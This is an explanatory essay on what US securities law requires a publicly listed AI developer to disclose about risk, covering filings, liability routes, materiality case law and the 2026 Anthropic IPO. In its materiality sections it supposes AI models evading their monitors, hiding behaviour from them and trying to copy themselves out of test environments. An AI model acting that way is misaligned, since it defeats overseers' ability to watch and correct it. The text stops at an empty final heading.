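# What a listed AI developer must tell investors about risk under US securities law

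## The filings, the duties and who can sue

United States securities law governs what a company must tell the people who buy its shares. Most of that law is in two federal statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 applies when a company offers securities for sale, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 applies to later trading and to the reports a listed company must give its investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, writes the detailed rules under both statutes and enforces them. Private investors can also enforce them by suing for their losses.

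Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, follow the same rules as a bank or a shipping line. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models, priced its initial public offering (IPO) on November 18, 2026. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has sent the SEC a draft filing and remains private. The rules exist to benefit investors, so a danger that AI poses to the public has to appear in a filing only if a rule requires it or if the company's other statements would be misleading without it. Even then, the danger must be material, meaning substantially likely to matter to a reasonable investor in light of everything else the investor is told.

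### The forms and the people who sign them

A company that wants to sell shares to the public for the first time files a registration statement on Form S-1. Its main part is the prospectus, the document that buyers receive, and practitioners commonly use "S-1" and "prospectus" interchangeably. SEC staff read drafts and comment on the disclosure, but they do not judge whether the shares are a good investment. Once the SEC declares the statement effective, the company may complete its sales. The company, its chief executive, its chief financial officer, its controller or chief accounting officer, and at least a majority of its directors all sign the statement.

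After the offering, the company files periodic reports. The 10-K is the annual report, with audited accounts and the same range of signatures as the S-1. The 10-Q covers each of the first three quarters of the year, with unaudited accounts and an update on any material changes. An authorized officer and the chief financial or accounting officer sign it. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, the chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify that, to their knowledge, each 10-K and 10-Q contains no material falsehood or misleading omission. Between these reports, the company files an 8-K, signed by one authorized officer, usually within four business days of an event on a fixed list, such as a change of chief executive or a bankruptcy.

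Most of the narrative content comes from Regulation S-K, a set of numbered "Items" that, as Securities Law Blog's *SEC Opens Public Comment On Regulation S-K* explains, has governed the non-financial side of these filings since the early 1980s. Three Items matter most for AI risk:

- Under Item 103, on legal proceedings, a company must describe material pending lawsuits outside the routine run of its business, including proceedings that it knows a government authority is contemplating.
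- Under Item 105, on risk factors, it must discuss the material factors that make an investment in it speculative or risky.
- Under Item 303, management's discussion and analysis, it must explain its financial results and describe known trends or uncertainties that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on them.

The duty under Item 303 depends on what management knows, so it can require disclosures that the list of risk factors does not. If a developer's managers know that a model's behavior is likely to delay a release that next year's revenue depends on, the delay may be a known uncertainty under Item 303 as well as a risk under Item 105.

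### Silence and half-truths

Together, the forms do not require a company to tell investors everything important it knows. Silence is not misleading unless the company had a duty to speak, a rule the Supreme Court stated in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) and that still holds. The duty can come from a form or an Item. It can also come from the company's own words, when it tells what lawyers call a half-truth, a statement that is accurate as far as it goes but misleads because of what it leaves out.

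*Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) distinguished the two more clearly. A Macquarie subsidiary stored bulk liquids, including a high-sulfur fuel oil that ships burned. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, a United Nations agency, adopted a sulfur cap that would shrink the market for that oil from 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, and its share price fell 41%. Moab, an investor, argued that Item 303 had required Macquarie to disclose the coming trend and that failing to do so was itself securities fraud.

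The Supreme Court held unanimously that a private plaintiff suing under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the SEC's general anti-fraud rule that covers misleading statements, must identify a statement that the omission made misleading. The Court compared a child who doesn't tell his parents he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert, and said only the second has told a half-truth. The SEC can still enforce Item 303 against a company that breaches it, whether or not an investor could sue.

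The line between silence and half-truth is slightly awkward for a listed AI developer, because writing more about safety increases its legal exposure unless what it writes is complete. If its 10-K contains nothing about how it tests its models, an investor who later learns of alarming test results has no statement to attack. If the 10-K says that the company tests every model for dangerous abilities before release, but omits that it released a model that had failed, the statement about testing is true but still a good candidate for a half-truth claim.

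Section 11 of the Securities Act also makes a company liable for leaving out of its registration statement, which includes the prospectus, a material fact that a rule required it to state, even if the omission does not make another statement misleading. The Court in *Macquarie* contrasted that wording with Rule 10b-5(b). Investors can therefore sue a developer solely for omitting a known trend from its S-1, but they generally cannot sue solely for the same omission from a later 10-K. However, when a listed company registers a further sale of shares, it often incorporates its periodic reports into the new registration statement by reference, and Section 11 then covers them too.

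### Who can sue, and what they must prove

Investors' main routes to court include Section 12(a)(2) of the 1933 Act and Rule 10b-5, which the SEC made under the 1934 Act. Section 12(a)(2) applies to people who sell securities using a misleading prospectus or oral communication. Rule 10b-5 is the general ban on fraud in buying or selling securities.

| | Section 11 | Section 12(a)(2) | Rule 10b-5 |
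|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement | Buyers in a public offering | Buyers and sellers of any security; the SEC |
| Whom they can sue | The company, everyone who signed, every director, the underwriters, and named experts for their own parts | Whoever sold them the shares or solicited the purchase for gain | Whoever made the statement or took part in the deceptive scheme |
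| What private plaintiffs must prove | A material falsehood, half-truth or omission of a required fact; not intent, and usually not reliance | A material falsehood or half-truth in the prospectus or an oral communication; neither intent nor reliance | A material falsehood, half-truth or deceptive scheme; scienter; reliance; a loss that the fraud caused |
| Main defenses | The buyer knew the truth; the loss had other causes; reasonable investigation (not open to the company) | The seller could not have known with reasonable care; the buyer knew; the loss had other causes | Failure of any element above; the safe harbor for forecasts |

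Underwriters are the banks that sell an offering to investors. Section 11 can reach many people. In *Sodha v. Golubowski*, a case in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit over the 2021 IPO of the online brokerage Robinhood, the defendants named in the caption include the company, its founders Baiju Bhatt and Vladimir Tenev, its finance chief, several outside directors and more than ten banks.

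The company's own liability is close to strict, so it cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. Directors and underwriters can, but they must show that they made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe that the document was accurate. Experts such as auditors are liable only for the parts that they prepared or certified, though the extent of that liability is still in some dispute. Mealey's reported in *High Court Won't Hear Case On Liability For Company's Financial Statements* (2026) that the Supreme Court declined in May to settle when an outside accountant is liable for a company's accounts. An outside organization that tests AI models would count as an expert only if the company named it, with its consent, as having prepared or certified part of the registration statement.

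The hardest element to prove under Rule 10b-5 is scienter, which means intent to deceive or, in most courts, severe recklessness. Congress made this harder in 1995 with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which requires plaintiffs to plead specific facts giving rise to a "strong inference" of scienter before they can obtain the company's internal documents. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), where shareholders accused a telecommunications equipment maker of overstating demand for its products, the Supreme Court held that a judge must read the complaint as a whole and weigh the inference of fraud against innocent explanations. The suit can proceed only if a reasonable person would find the inference of fraud cogent and at least as compelling as any innocent one.

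That comparison matters for claims about AI safety because innocent explanations are often easy to find. Researchers disagree about what a test result means, and the executive who signed the filing may never have heard of the result. An investor who sues under Section 11 can ignore these explanations because the claim doesn't require proof of intent.

Under Section 11, investors can sue only if they bought shares traceable to the registration statement they are challenging, as a unanimous Supreme Court held in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023). Slack, the workplace messaging company, went public in 2019 through a direct listing, in which existing shareholders sell to the public without underwriters. On the first day, 118 million registered and 165 million unregistered shares were available for sale. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 30,000 shares that day and 220,000 later. After the price fell, he sued over the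 registration statement, but he could not show whether the shares he bought were registered.

Early buyers in an ordinary IPO can easily trace their shares to the offering. Insiders usually agree with the underwriters not to sell for about six months, so nearly every share on the market in that period comes from the offering. Once insiders start selling unregistered shares, those shares mix with the registered ones in brokers' accounts, and later buyers may be unable to trace theirs. The pool of people who can bring a Section 11 claim therefore shrinks over time. A buyer must also sue within one year of discovering the falsehood, or of when reasonable diligence would have uncovered it, and in any case within three years of the offering.

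### What a Section 11 claim can cost

Section 11 sets a formula for damages. For a buyer who still holds the shares, the starting point is the price paid (capped at the offering price) minus the value of the shares when the suit begins.

Take a company that sells 600 million shares at $100. Its prospectus contains a material falsehood, the truth comes out, and the shares are worth $70 when investors file suit. The loss is $30 a share:

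($100 − $70) × 600 million = $18 billion

That figure is the maximum. Buyers who cannot trace their shares recover nothing, and the defendants can reduce the damages by proving that part of the drop had other causes. If they show that $12 of the $30 came from a general slump in technology shares, the maximum falls to $18 a share, or $10.8 billion. A buyer who sold at $85 before the suit can claim only $15, and damages for a buyer who paid $130 in the market are still measured from $100.

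Under Rule 10b-5 the investor has to prove that the fraud caused the loss, whereas under Section 11 the defendants have to prove that something else did. An AI developer's share price may also move on a rival's model launch or a rumor about chips, so separating the causes could require expensive expert work on both sides.

Anthropic sold more shares than the company in the example, at a lower price. According to Anthropic, the offering was 980 million shares at $83 each, of which existing stockholders sold about 23.6 million and Anthropic sold the rest. If the shares lost 30% of their value, the same ceiling would be about $24.4 billion, excluding any shares the underwriters bought under their option for another 147 million.

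### Forecasts and the safe harbor

A prediction can turn out wrong without having been dishonest, so the 1995 Act gave forward-looking statements a safe harbor against private suits. A company is not liable for a statement if it labels the statement as forward-looking and includes meaningful warnings about the specific factors that could make events turn out differently. Even without adequate warnings, the plaintiff must prove that the speaker actually knew the forecast was false, and proving recklessness is not enough.

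The safe harbor has several exclusions, and the most important here is for statements made in connection with an initial public offering. It also covers only companies that already file periodic reports. The statute therefore does not protect a developer that forecasts revenue or the arrival of a more capable model in its first prospectus, but it does protect similar forecasts in the developer's later 10-Ks. Under an older court doctrine, "bespeaks caution," specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial, including in an offering. Neither the safe harbor nor the doctrine protects a false statement about the present or the past. The safe harbor applies only to private actions, so it does not bind the SEC.

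### What already applies to private companies

Rule 10b-5 prohibits fraud in the purchase or sale of any security, so it covers a private AI developer that raises money from venture funds or lets employees sell their shares. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed, and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, with raising more than $700 million through false statements about its technology. The same rule applies to what OpenAI tells its investors about its models today.

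Listing changes who can sue and how easily. Section 11 claims require a registration statement, and in *Gustafson v. Alloyd* (1995) the Supreme Court confined Section 12(a)(2) to public offerings. Listing also makes class actions under Rule 10b-5 far more practical. In an efficient public market, courts presume that the share price reflects the company's public statements, so investors can claim to have relied on a statement they never read. Investors in a private company normally have to prove that they each relied on the statement, and large investors have often signed contracts that limit what they can claim to have relied on.

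### Where things stand in December 2026

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026, that it had confidentially submitted a draft S-1. Confidential submission lets a company go through SEC review before competitors and the press can read the document. The company must file publicly at least 15 days before its roadshow, the presentations where it and its underwriters pitch the shares to investors. Anthropic filed publicly on October 26 and began its roadshow exactly 15 days later, planning to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each (Anthropic, 2026). Demand was higher than expected. On November 18, the SEC declared the registration statement effective and the company set the final terms. Krudy (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* that the offering raised $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Trading on Nasdaq was due to begin the next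 day.

Under Section 11, a court would therefore judge whether Anthropic's prospectus was accurate as of November 18. Section 12(a)(2) covers oral communications as well as the written prospectus, so it applies to the company's spoken statements at the roadshow.

OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On June 8 it announced that it had submitted a confidential S-1, explaining that it expected the news to leak (quoted by CBS News in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). It had not decided on timing and thought some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that it would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says*). By early November its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO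 in 2027*). A confidential draft creates no Section 11 liability, which begins only when a registration statement becomes effective.

The reporting rules may change before OpenAI lists. On May 5, 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies replace the 10-Q with a single half-yearly report on a new Form 10-S. The report would be due 40 or 45 days after the period ends, according to Newsfile's *SEC Proposes Amendments to Permit Optional Semiannual Reporting by Public Companies*. Pillsbury notes that reporting companies of any size could choose this option through a checkbox on the 10-K, so Anthropic could too. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* cites a count by the accounting professor Tzachi Zach in which 99.5% of more than 170,000 original comment letters opposed the idea. The SEC can still adopt the change despite the letters. If it does, investors in a company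 that switches could wait up to twice as long for a routine update, and between reports they would rely more on the 8-K, which covers a fixed list of events.

Two further proposals followed on May 19. According to Manatt's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Advance "Make IPOs Great Again" Agenda*, they would make it easier for listed companies to sell more shares and give newly listed ones a longer period of lighter regulation. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, also wants to rework Regulation S-K. In *SEC Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* he asked for comments by April 13 on how to cut immaterial disclosure from it. Jones Day (2026) reports that he and James Moloney, who heads the SEC division that reviews company filings, consider risk factors too long and too defensive, and have suggested a standard set of baseline risks as one remedy. On November 13 the SEC issued a formal proposal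 on executive pay, and its announcement (SEC, 2026) quoted Atkins calling the other actions in his program "previously proposed." The agency had adopted none of these changes by then. For now, a listed developer must file quarterly and follow Items 103, 105 and 303 in their current form.

The Supreme Court could change Section 11 before the SEC changes its forms. Also on November 13, it agreed to hear *Robinhood Markets, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Vinod Sodha, et al* (2026), docket 25-944. Robinhood went public in July 2021, after a surge of interest in "meme stocks" such as GameStop and in the cryptocurrency dogecoin had increased its trading volumes. *US Supreme Court to consider lawsuit over Robinhood's 2021 IPO* (Chung, 2026) reports the investors' claim that the offering documents failed to disclose that the surge had already subsided and that traditional customers were leaving. Robinhood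 replies that it warned at length about a downturn from those peaks. A trial judge dismissed the case in 2024, but the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived it in 2025.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, two questions are before the Court. The first is whether omitting interim financial data can violate Section 11 merely because investors might consider the data material, regardless of whether the omission made any statement misleading. The second is whether Item 303 requires a company to disclose and quantify such data before its quarterly report is due.

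The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-enterprise group that supports Robinhood, illustrates the first question with a hypothetical company that reports $10 million of revenue for the first quarter. The company goes public a month or two into the second quarter, when internal figures look worse. The first-quarter number is still correct and could mislead only someone who took it as a promise about the second quarter. The Ninth Circuit saw no need to separate the duty to disclose from materiality in such a case. It relied on earlier authority that it is hard to imagine a company withholding material information without making a prior statement misleading. Alston & Bird's *Robinhood Markets Inc. v. Sodha* (2026) describes the ruling as a departure from other appeals courts. The plaintiffs reject this framing and call Robinhood's statements "classic half-truths."

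The statute's wording seems to favor Robinhood on the first question. Section 11 covers omissions that are material and also "necessary to make the statements therein not misleading," and a test of materiality alone would make the quoted words redundant. The federal government also supports Robinhood. The Item 303 question looks closer, because a company can know of a trend before the quarter has ended.

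The case is about revenue and customers, but the same clause governs what a prospectus contains about safety. A developer might accurately report a model's reassuring test results from September, get much worse results in early November, and have its registration statement declared effective two weeks later. If courts applied the Ninth Circuit's approach to these facts, investors would need to show only that the November results were material. On Robinhood's reading, they would also have to show that omitting those results made the September passage misleading, which they might well manage, depending on the company's exact wording. Anthropic is based in San Francisco, where the Ninth Circuit's reading currently binds federal trial judges. The Supreme Court should rule by the end of June 2027, and its decision will apply to the prospectus Anthropic has already used and to any that OpenAI files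 later.

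## Deciding whether a catastrophic risk is material

A developer that gets bad test results two weeks before its offering has to decide whether those results are material. Neither statute defines the word. Lawyers take the definition from three Supreme Court decisions and also consult an SEC staff bulletin on accounting errors. None of these sources sets a numerical threshold for how likely or how costly a catastrophe must be before the risk belongs in the prospectus.

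### The reasonable investor and the "total mix"

The basic test comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC and placed five nominees on its ten-member board. The two companies then sent TSC's shareholders a proxy statement (a document asking for their votes) that proposed National acquire TSC. Northway, a shareholder, complained that the statement omitted several facts, including that National's president chaired TSC's board. A federal appeals court sided with Northway, reasoning that a fact is material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important.

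The Supreme Court thought this bar was too low, because managers who could be liable for omitting anything that might matter would protect themselves by burying shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information." The Court held that an omitted fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. Put another way, there must be a substantial likelihood that the shareholder would have seen the fact as significantly changing the "total mix" of available information. A plaintiff does not have to prove that the fact would have changed the shareholder's decision, only that the shareholder would have given it real weight.

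Northway had not shown enough to win without a trial. The proxy statement prominently disclosed the 34% stake, the five nominees and their jobs at National, so disclosing the chairmanship would have added fairly little. The Court noted that the statement would have been misleading if the companies had left out the stake and the nominees, whether or not National controlled TSC.

By the same reasoning, a general sentence about the dangers of advanced AI adds little to the total mix of information when the company's chief executive has already published essays on them. An unpublished test in which the company's next model evaded its monitors adds much more.

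The Court also left most of these judgments to the trier of fact, usually a jury. A judge can find an omission material without a trial only if reasonable minds could not differ. A lawyer who cuts a safety finding from a draft prospectus is therefore predicting how a jury would judge the omission several years later, probably after something has gone wrong.

### Events that may never happen

The facts in *TSC* already existed when the shareholders voted, whereas a catastrophe may never occur. The US Supreme Court addressed uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), which also supplied the rule on silence. From September 1976, managers at Basic Inc. discussed a merger with Combustion Engineering. In 1977 and 1978 the company made three public statements denying that it was in merger talks or knew of any reason for the heavy trading in its shares. In December 1978 its board accepted an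 offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

The Court held that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing the probability that it will occur against its expected magnitude for the company. It rejected Basic's argument that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court endorsed a passage by Judge Henry Friendly, who reasoned that being bought out is the most important event in a small company's life, "its death." News of such a merger can therefore become material at an earlier stage than news of a lesser deal, even though many mergers fail at that stage.

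Friendly's reasoning supports disclosing a small chance that a regulator closes an AI developer, but it is unclear how small that chance can be. The Court set no minimum, and early merger talks succeed far more often than one time in a hundred. The Court expressly left open how to treat other speculative information, such as earnings forecasts, although lower courts have since applied the balancing test to many kinds of uncertain event. A 1% chance of closure would probably fall short of the "reasonably likely" threshold in Item 303 but could still be material under *Basic*.

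The Court suggested gauging probability by how seriously the company's own leaders took the event. In a merger, the signs include board resolutions and instructions to investment bankers. For an AI developer, they might be a board meeting about whether to withdraw a model, or a decision to delay a release. A company that has twice postponed a launch because of a test result will struggle to argue that the result was too speculative to mention.

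### Thin evidence and small percentages

Evidence of AI danger is often thin, perhaps a few alarming outputs among thousands of test runs. The Supreme Court considered thin evidence of harm in a case about Zicam, a cold remedy that brought in about 70% of Matrixx Initiatives' revenue. Matrixx received reports that some users had lost their sense of smell but did not tell investors. It later argued that the reports were immaterial because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Court unanimously rejected that argument in 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano*.

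Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that judging materiality by statistical significance would "artificially exclude" information that a reasonable investor would want (quoted in *High Court Rejects "Statistical Significance" Materiality Argument*, Jim Hamilton's blog, 2011). Regulators and doctors sometimes act without statistically significant evidence. New England Biz Law Update (2011) notes that the Food and Drug Administration warned Matrixx in 2009, citing reports and studies that were not statistically significant. If experts act on such evidence, investors may reasonably do so too.

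The decision does not make every complaint material. Pillsbury's *High Court Rejects Statistical Significance as Materiality Test* explains that a court looks at the source, content and context of the reports, and at what the company has said publicly on the subject.

Suppose that in 3 of 2,000 test runs a model tries to copy itself out of its test environment. After *Matrixx*, the developer cannot dismiss the result just because three is a small number. It has to ask who ran the test, how closely the setup resembled real use, and whether a regulator or a large customer would act on the finding. Three attempts in a contrived scenario are probably immaterial, but it would be much harder to justify omitting the same behavior from disclosures if it occurred on a customer's servers. The comparison with Zicam is imperfect, because everyone agrees that losing the sense of smell is an injury, while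 researchers often disagree about whether a test result predicts any injury.

Accountants also use a common numerical rule of thumb, by which an error that changes a figure by less than 5% is immaterial. The SEC staff's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) accepts 5% as a first step but says that relying exclusively on any percentage "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law." A smaller error can still be material if it hides a change in a trend, turns a loss into a profit, affects compliance with regulations or conceals an unlawful transaction. If managers expect news of an error to move the share price sharply, they should also take that into account.

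The bulletin gives the views of SEC staff and, unlike an SEC rule, is not binding. The staff wrote it for errors in financial statements, so it applies to a passage about model safety only by analogy. The analogy is reasonable because the staff based their guidance on the *TSC* test.

### Putting numbers on the balance

The opinion in *Basic* refers to balancing an event's probability and magnitude. NYU Law's *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* interprets this as multiplying the two, which gives an expected loss. The table below shows this calculation for a developer worth $1 trillion, assuming that closure, bankruptcy or human extinction would make its shares worthless.

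| Event | Probability | Shareholders' loss if it happens | Expected loss | Share of company's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A $100 billion liability | 5% | $100 billion | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| Forced closure | 1% | $1 trillion | $10 billion | 1% |
| Bankruptcy | 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% |
| Human extinction | 10% | $1 trillion | $100 billion | 10% |

For someone who paid Anthropic's offer price of $83, a 1% chance of forced closure is an expected loss of 83 cents a share.

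The expected losses from the liability and the closure are both well under 5%, but a company would be mistaken to omit these risks on the basis of the accountants' rule of thumb. That rule concerns the size of an error that has already occurred, whereas an expected loss is an average over very different outcomes. The $100 billion liability would take a tenth of the company's value, and forced closure would take all of it. Most investors care about that spread as well as the average, and Friendly's remark about a company's death suggests that courts may give total loss some extra weight.

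Multiplying also leaves out what investors already know. Suppose the share price reflects a 1% chance of forced closure, and an unpublished test result would raise a well-informed estimate to 4%. The result is then worth roughly:

(4% − 1%) × $1 trillion = $30 billion

If the market had already assumed 4%, the same result would add almost nothing to the total mix of information. But nobody can measure these probabilities the way an insurer measures the chance of a house fire, so two honest executives could put the risk of closure at 0.2% and 5%, giving expected losses of $2 billion and $50 billion.

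People in the industry use the table's 10% figure for the chance of extinction. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic researcher had put the odds higher. A shareholder's expected loss on the shares is the same for a 10% chance of extinction as for a 10% chance of bankruptcy, because a shareholder cannot lose more than the shares. In an extinction the shareholder would also lose everything else, but that would happen whether or not they had bought the shares.

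### Whether extinction can be material

One argument is that the risk of human extinction is not material to a share purchase, because extinction would affect investors whether or not they bought the share. Investors use disclosure to choose between securities. Suppose a share in an AI developer and a share in a railway will each be worth $100 if all goes well. A 10% chance that the developer goes bankrupt lowers the expected value of its share to $90 and leaves the railway's at $100, which gives the investor a reason to prefer the railway. A 10% chance of human extinction lowers both to $90, so knowing about it does not help the investor choose between them. Moving the money into government bonds or cash would not help either.

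The SEC's rules lend this some support, because Item 105 discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. Ervine (2026) raised a practical difficulty too, asking who would be left to sue, in *AI: Should Risk Factors Warn of Terminator's 'Judgment Day'?*, a half-joking post on a blog for securities lawyers. The website The State of AI suggested that a warning of extinction would be "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error."

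Some financial analysts don't ask about catastrophic risk. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Naveen Sarma, an analyst at the rating agency S&P, answered "No" when asked whether investors care about an AI apocalypse, and added that the end of civilization doesn't really come up in meetings. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence said the focus was on revenue. A few interviews can't settle what a reasonable investor would consider important, but a defendant would call analysts like these as witnesses.

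The argument has a small gap because it assumes that the investor has already decided to invest in something. A person who learns of a 10% chance of extinction might sensibly save less and spend more now, which affects whether to buy any shares. However, the same reasoning applies to every asset, so it gives no reason for this company in particular to disclose the risk.

The wording of Item 105 is a better reply, though not a complete one. It asks what makes an investment in the company speculative or risky, not whether other investments carry the same risk. Prospectuses routinely warn of wars and recessions, which hurt most companies at once. And the risk isn't really generic if the company's own product might cause it. But Item 105 covers only *material* factors, so a defendant can repeat the argument about choosing between securities when the court considers materiality.

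A fact that raises the chance of extinction nearly always raises the chance of smaller events that would harm the developer but not, say, a railway company. If a test shows that a model can hide its behavior from monitors, the effect on the odds of extinction may be tiny and impossible to measure, but the effect on the odds of a recall, a lawsuit or the loss of a large customer is much easier to see. Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, told Axios that he worries less about the end of humanity than about operational or security failures. He pointed to CrowdStrike, the security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

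Fear of extinction can also hurt the company even if no catastrophe occurs. The investor Paul Kedrosky told Axios that some investors expect talk of doom to prompt the White House to take a stake in the company, diluting other shareholders. In June, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described the problem as the government's ability to shut the company down. As the extinction warnings spread, the British politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

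Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for governments to have legal authority to block the release of dangerous models, backed by penalties tied to a developer's global revenue. Such a law would matter a great deal to an investor choosing between the developer and the railway.

Fear of AI may also raise a developer's share price. Singh thought that if AI is this dangerous, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. It is therefore hard to predict whether a frightening test result would raise or lower the price. The result can still be material, because investors want to know about facts that could move the price a long way in either direction.

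Shareholders could sue after a lesser catastrophe, which also answers Ervine's question about who could bring a suit. In *Nobody Can Read the Prospectus* (2026), the Bloomberg columnist Levine repeated his maxim that "everything is securities fraud", meaning that when something bad happens at a company and its shares fall, the shareholders sue because nobody told them about it. They could sue even before a disaster. If a leaked memo showed that executives had hidden a dangerous test result, the share price could fall that afternoon, and every buyer would be available to sue.

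Another reply is that some investors care about more than money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. The Hitavada's *IPO-bound Anthropic warns of 'risks to humanity'* (2026) quotes the founders calling the company "a deeply values-driven organisation" in a letter in the prospectus. Someone who bought shares because of those values would want to know whether the company was making extinction more or less likely, even if the answer didn't affect the share price.

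This reply is legally weaker because the *TSC* test is objective, and courts have usually assumed that the reasonable investor is interested in financial return. A minority of idealistic buyers would probably not change that assumption. Those buyers would have a better case if the company had made misleading statements about its mission, because a company that promotes its shares partly on its values would struggle to argue that no reasonable buyer took those values seriously.

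Given these replies, the case for treating a bare probability of extinction as material is fairly weak, but the case for treating the evidence behind the estimate as material is often strong. A developer's lawyers have little reason to rely on this distinction to leave extinction out of a filing. Ervine observed that the chief executives of these companies discuss the danger in public, and that it would be strange for a prospectus to promise a better world without mentioning the possibility of extinction. Anthropic included a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity," as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

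The first-day rise in Anthropic's share price is poor evidence that its prospectus's warning about existential risks was immaterial. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026) reports that the shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. But the offer price already took account of the warning, and the company's leaders had been giving similar warnings for years.

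### Harm to investors and harm to the public

Even a complete list of material risks would leave out much of the harm that AI could do, because the law counts only what reaches the shareholder. Suppose that the $1 trillion developer has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $5 trillion of damage. If the victims took the entire company in compensation, they would still be $4 trillion short:

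Shareholders' expected loss: 1% × $1 trillion = $10 billion

Public's expected uncompensated loss: 1% × $4 trillion = $40 billion

If the accident did $50 trillion of damage, the shareholders' expected loss would still be $10 billion, while the public's would rise to $490 billion.

Many shareholders belong to both groups. A retirement fund that owns shares in every listed company would bear part of the remaining $4 trillion through its other holdings. Direct Message News quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Anthropic of failing to answer for potential threats to Americans' retirements and the financial system. But the fund would suffer the losses in its other holdings whether or not it bought the developer's shares, so the argument that those losses are material is as weak as it is for extinction.

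Other harms may never affect the share price. If doctors gradually lose skills because they rely on software, patients are harmed, and no court may ever trace that harm to a particular developer. Direct Message News also stresses that buyers of the shares received a warning and a chance of profit, while everyone else carries the risk without having consented to it.

In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026), Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, points out that about 30% of the 240,000-word filing concerns risk. He notes that it covers harms such as job losses and rogue agents only as possible costs to Anthropic. To fill this gap, he proposes that the company also file a "Public Risk Statement" on the harm its products could do to everyone else.

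He draws the new statement's contents from a register of 103 AI risks that he assembled in a research collaboration with the charity Oxfam. He finds cases in the register that are missing from the prospectus, including a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who labelled traumatic content. He reports that the prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions loss of skills. The new statement would have to state who checks the AI's work and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

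Chakravorti also relies on Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation. Delaware requires such a corporation to give its stockholders a statement, at least every two years, on how it has served its stated purpose and the people it affects. He thinks Anthropic's disclosures on this subject describe its efforts rather than its results. He adds that harms to outsiders eventually matter to investors, who may one day have to pay for them.

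That last claim is in tension with the proposal. If a harm is likely enough to end up hurting shareholders, and the effect on them would be large enough, Items 105 and 303 may already require the company to disclose it. The second document is most useful for harms that will never reach shareholders, and the case for disclosing those has to rest on what a company owes the public. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation gives Chakravorti a reasonable basis for that argument, but it would not work for a developer organized as an ordinary corporation.

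His examples are also not obviously Anthropic's to report. The Dutch algorithm predates the company's products, and the Kenyan workers labeled text for OpenAI. A company can describe what its own models do, but it cannot easily measure a slow loss of skill among doctors who use many different products. If asked to cover all 103 entries, it might well produce the avalanche of trivial information that worried the Court in *TSC*.

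Other laws can also require public disclosure. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), a policy proposal from June, would have developers publish summaries of their safety tests, a report with each major model and a risk report at least every six months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has defended this kind of transparency as a way to inform the public and scientists, but has warned that safety laws written too early could create "pointless or low-value compliance requirements." The public would learn more about dangerous abilities from these reports than it can from a prospectus. The reports would be less useful for understanding Chakravorti's examples, because the proposed tests cover only four categories of risk.

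Enforcement may be the hardest part. If investors read the public statement, a falsehood in it could support a Rule 10b-5 claim, so the company's lawyers would probably edit it as cautiously as the prospectus. The Dutch benefits claimant, who owns no shares, could not sue under that rule. To protect such people, a legislature would have to let them or a regulator enforce the statement. It would also have to define which harms to the public are serious enough to include.

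## Writing risk factors that hold up in court

A developer that discloses a risk it considers material can still face liability if it describes the risk poorly. In several recent cases, investors sued over a danger that the company had warned them about. Some of those suits survived because the company had left out how large the risk was, or had said something "may" happen when it was already happening.

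### What Item 105 requires

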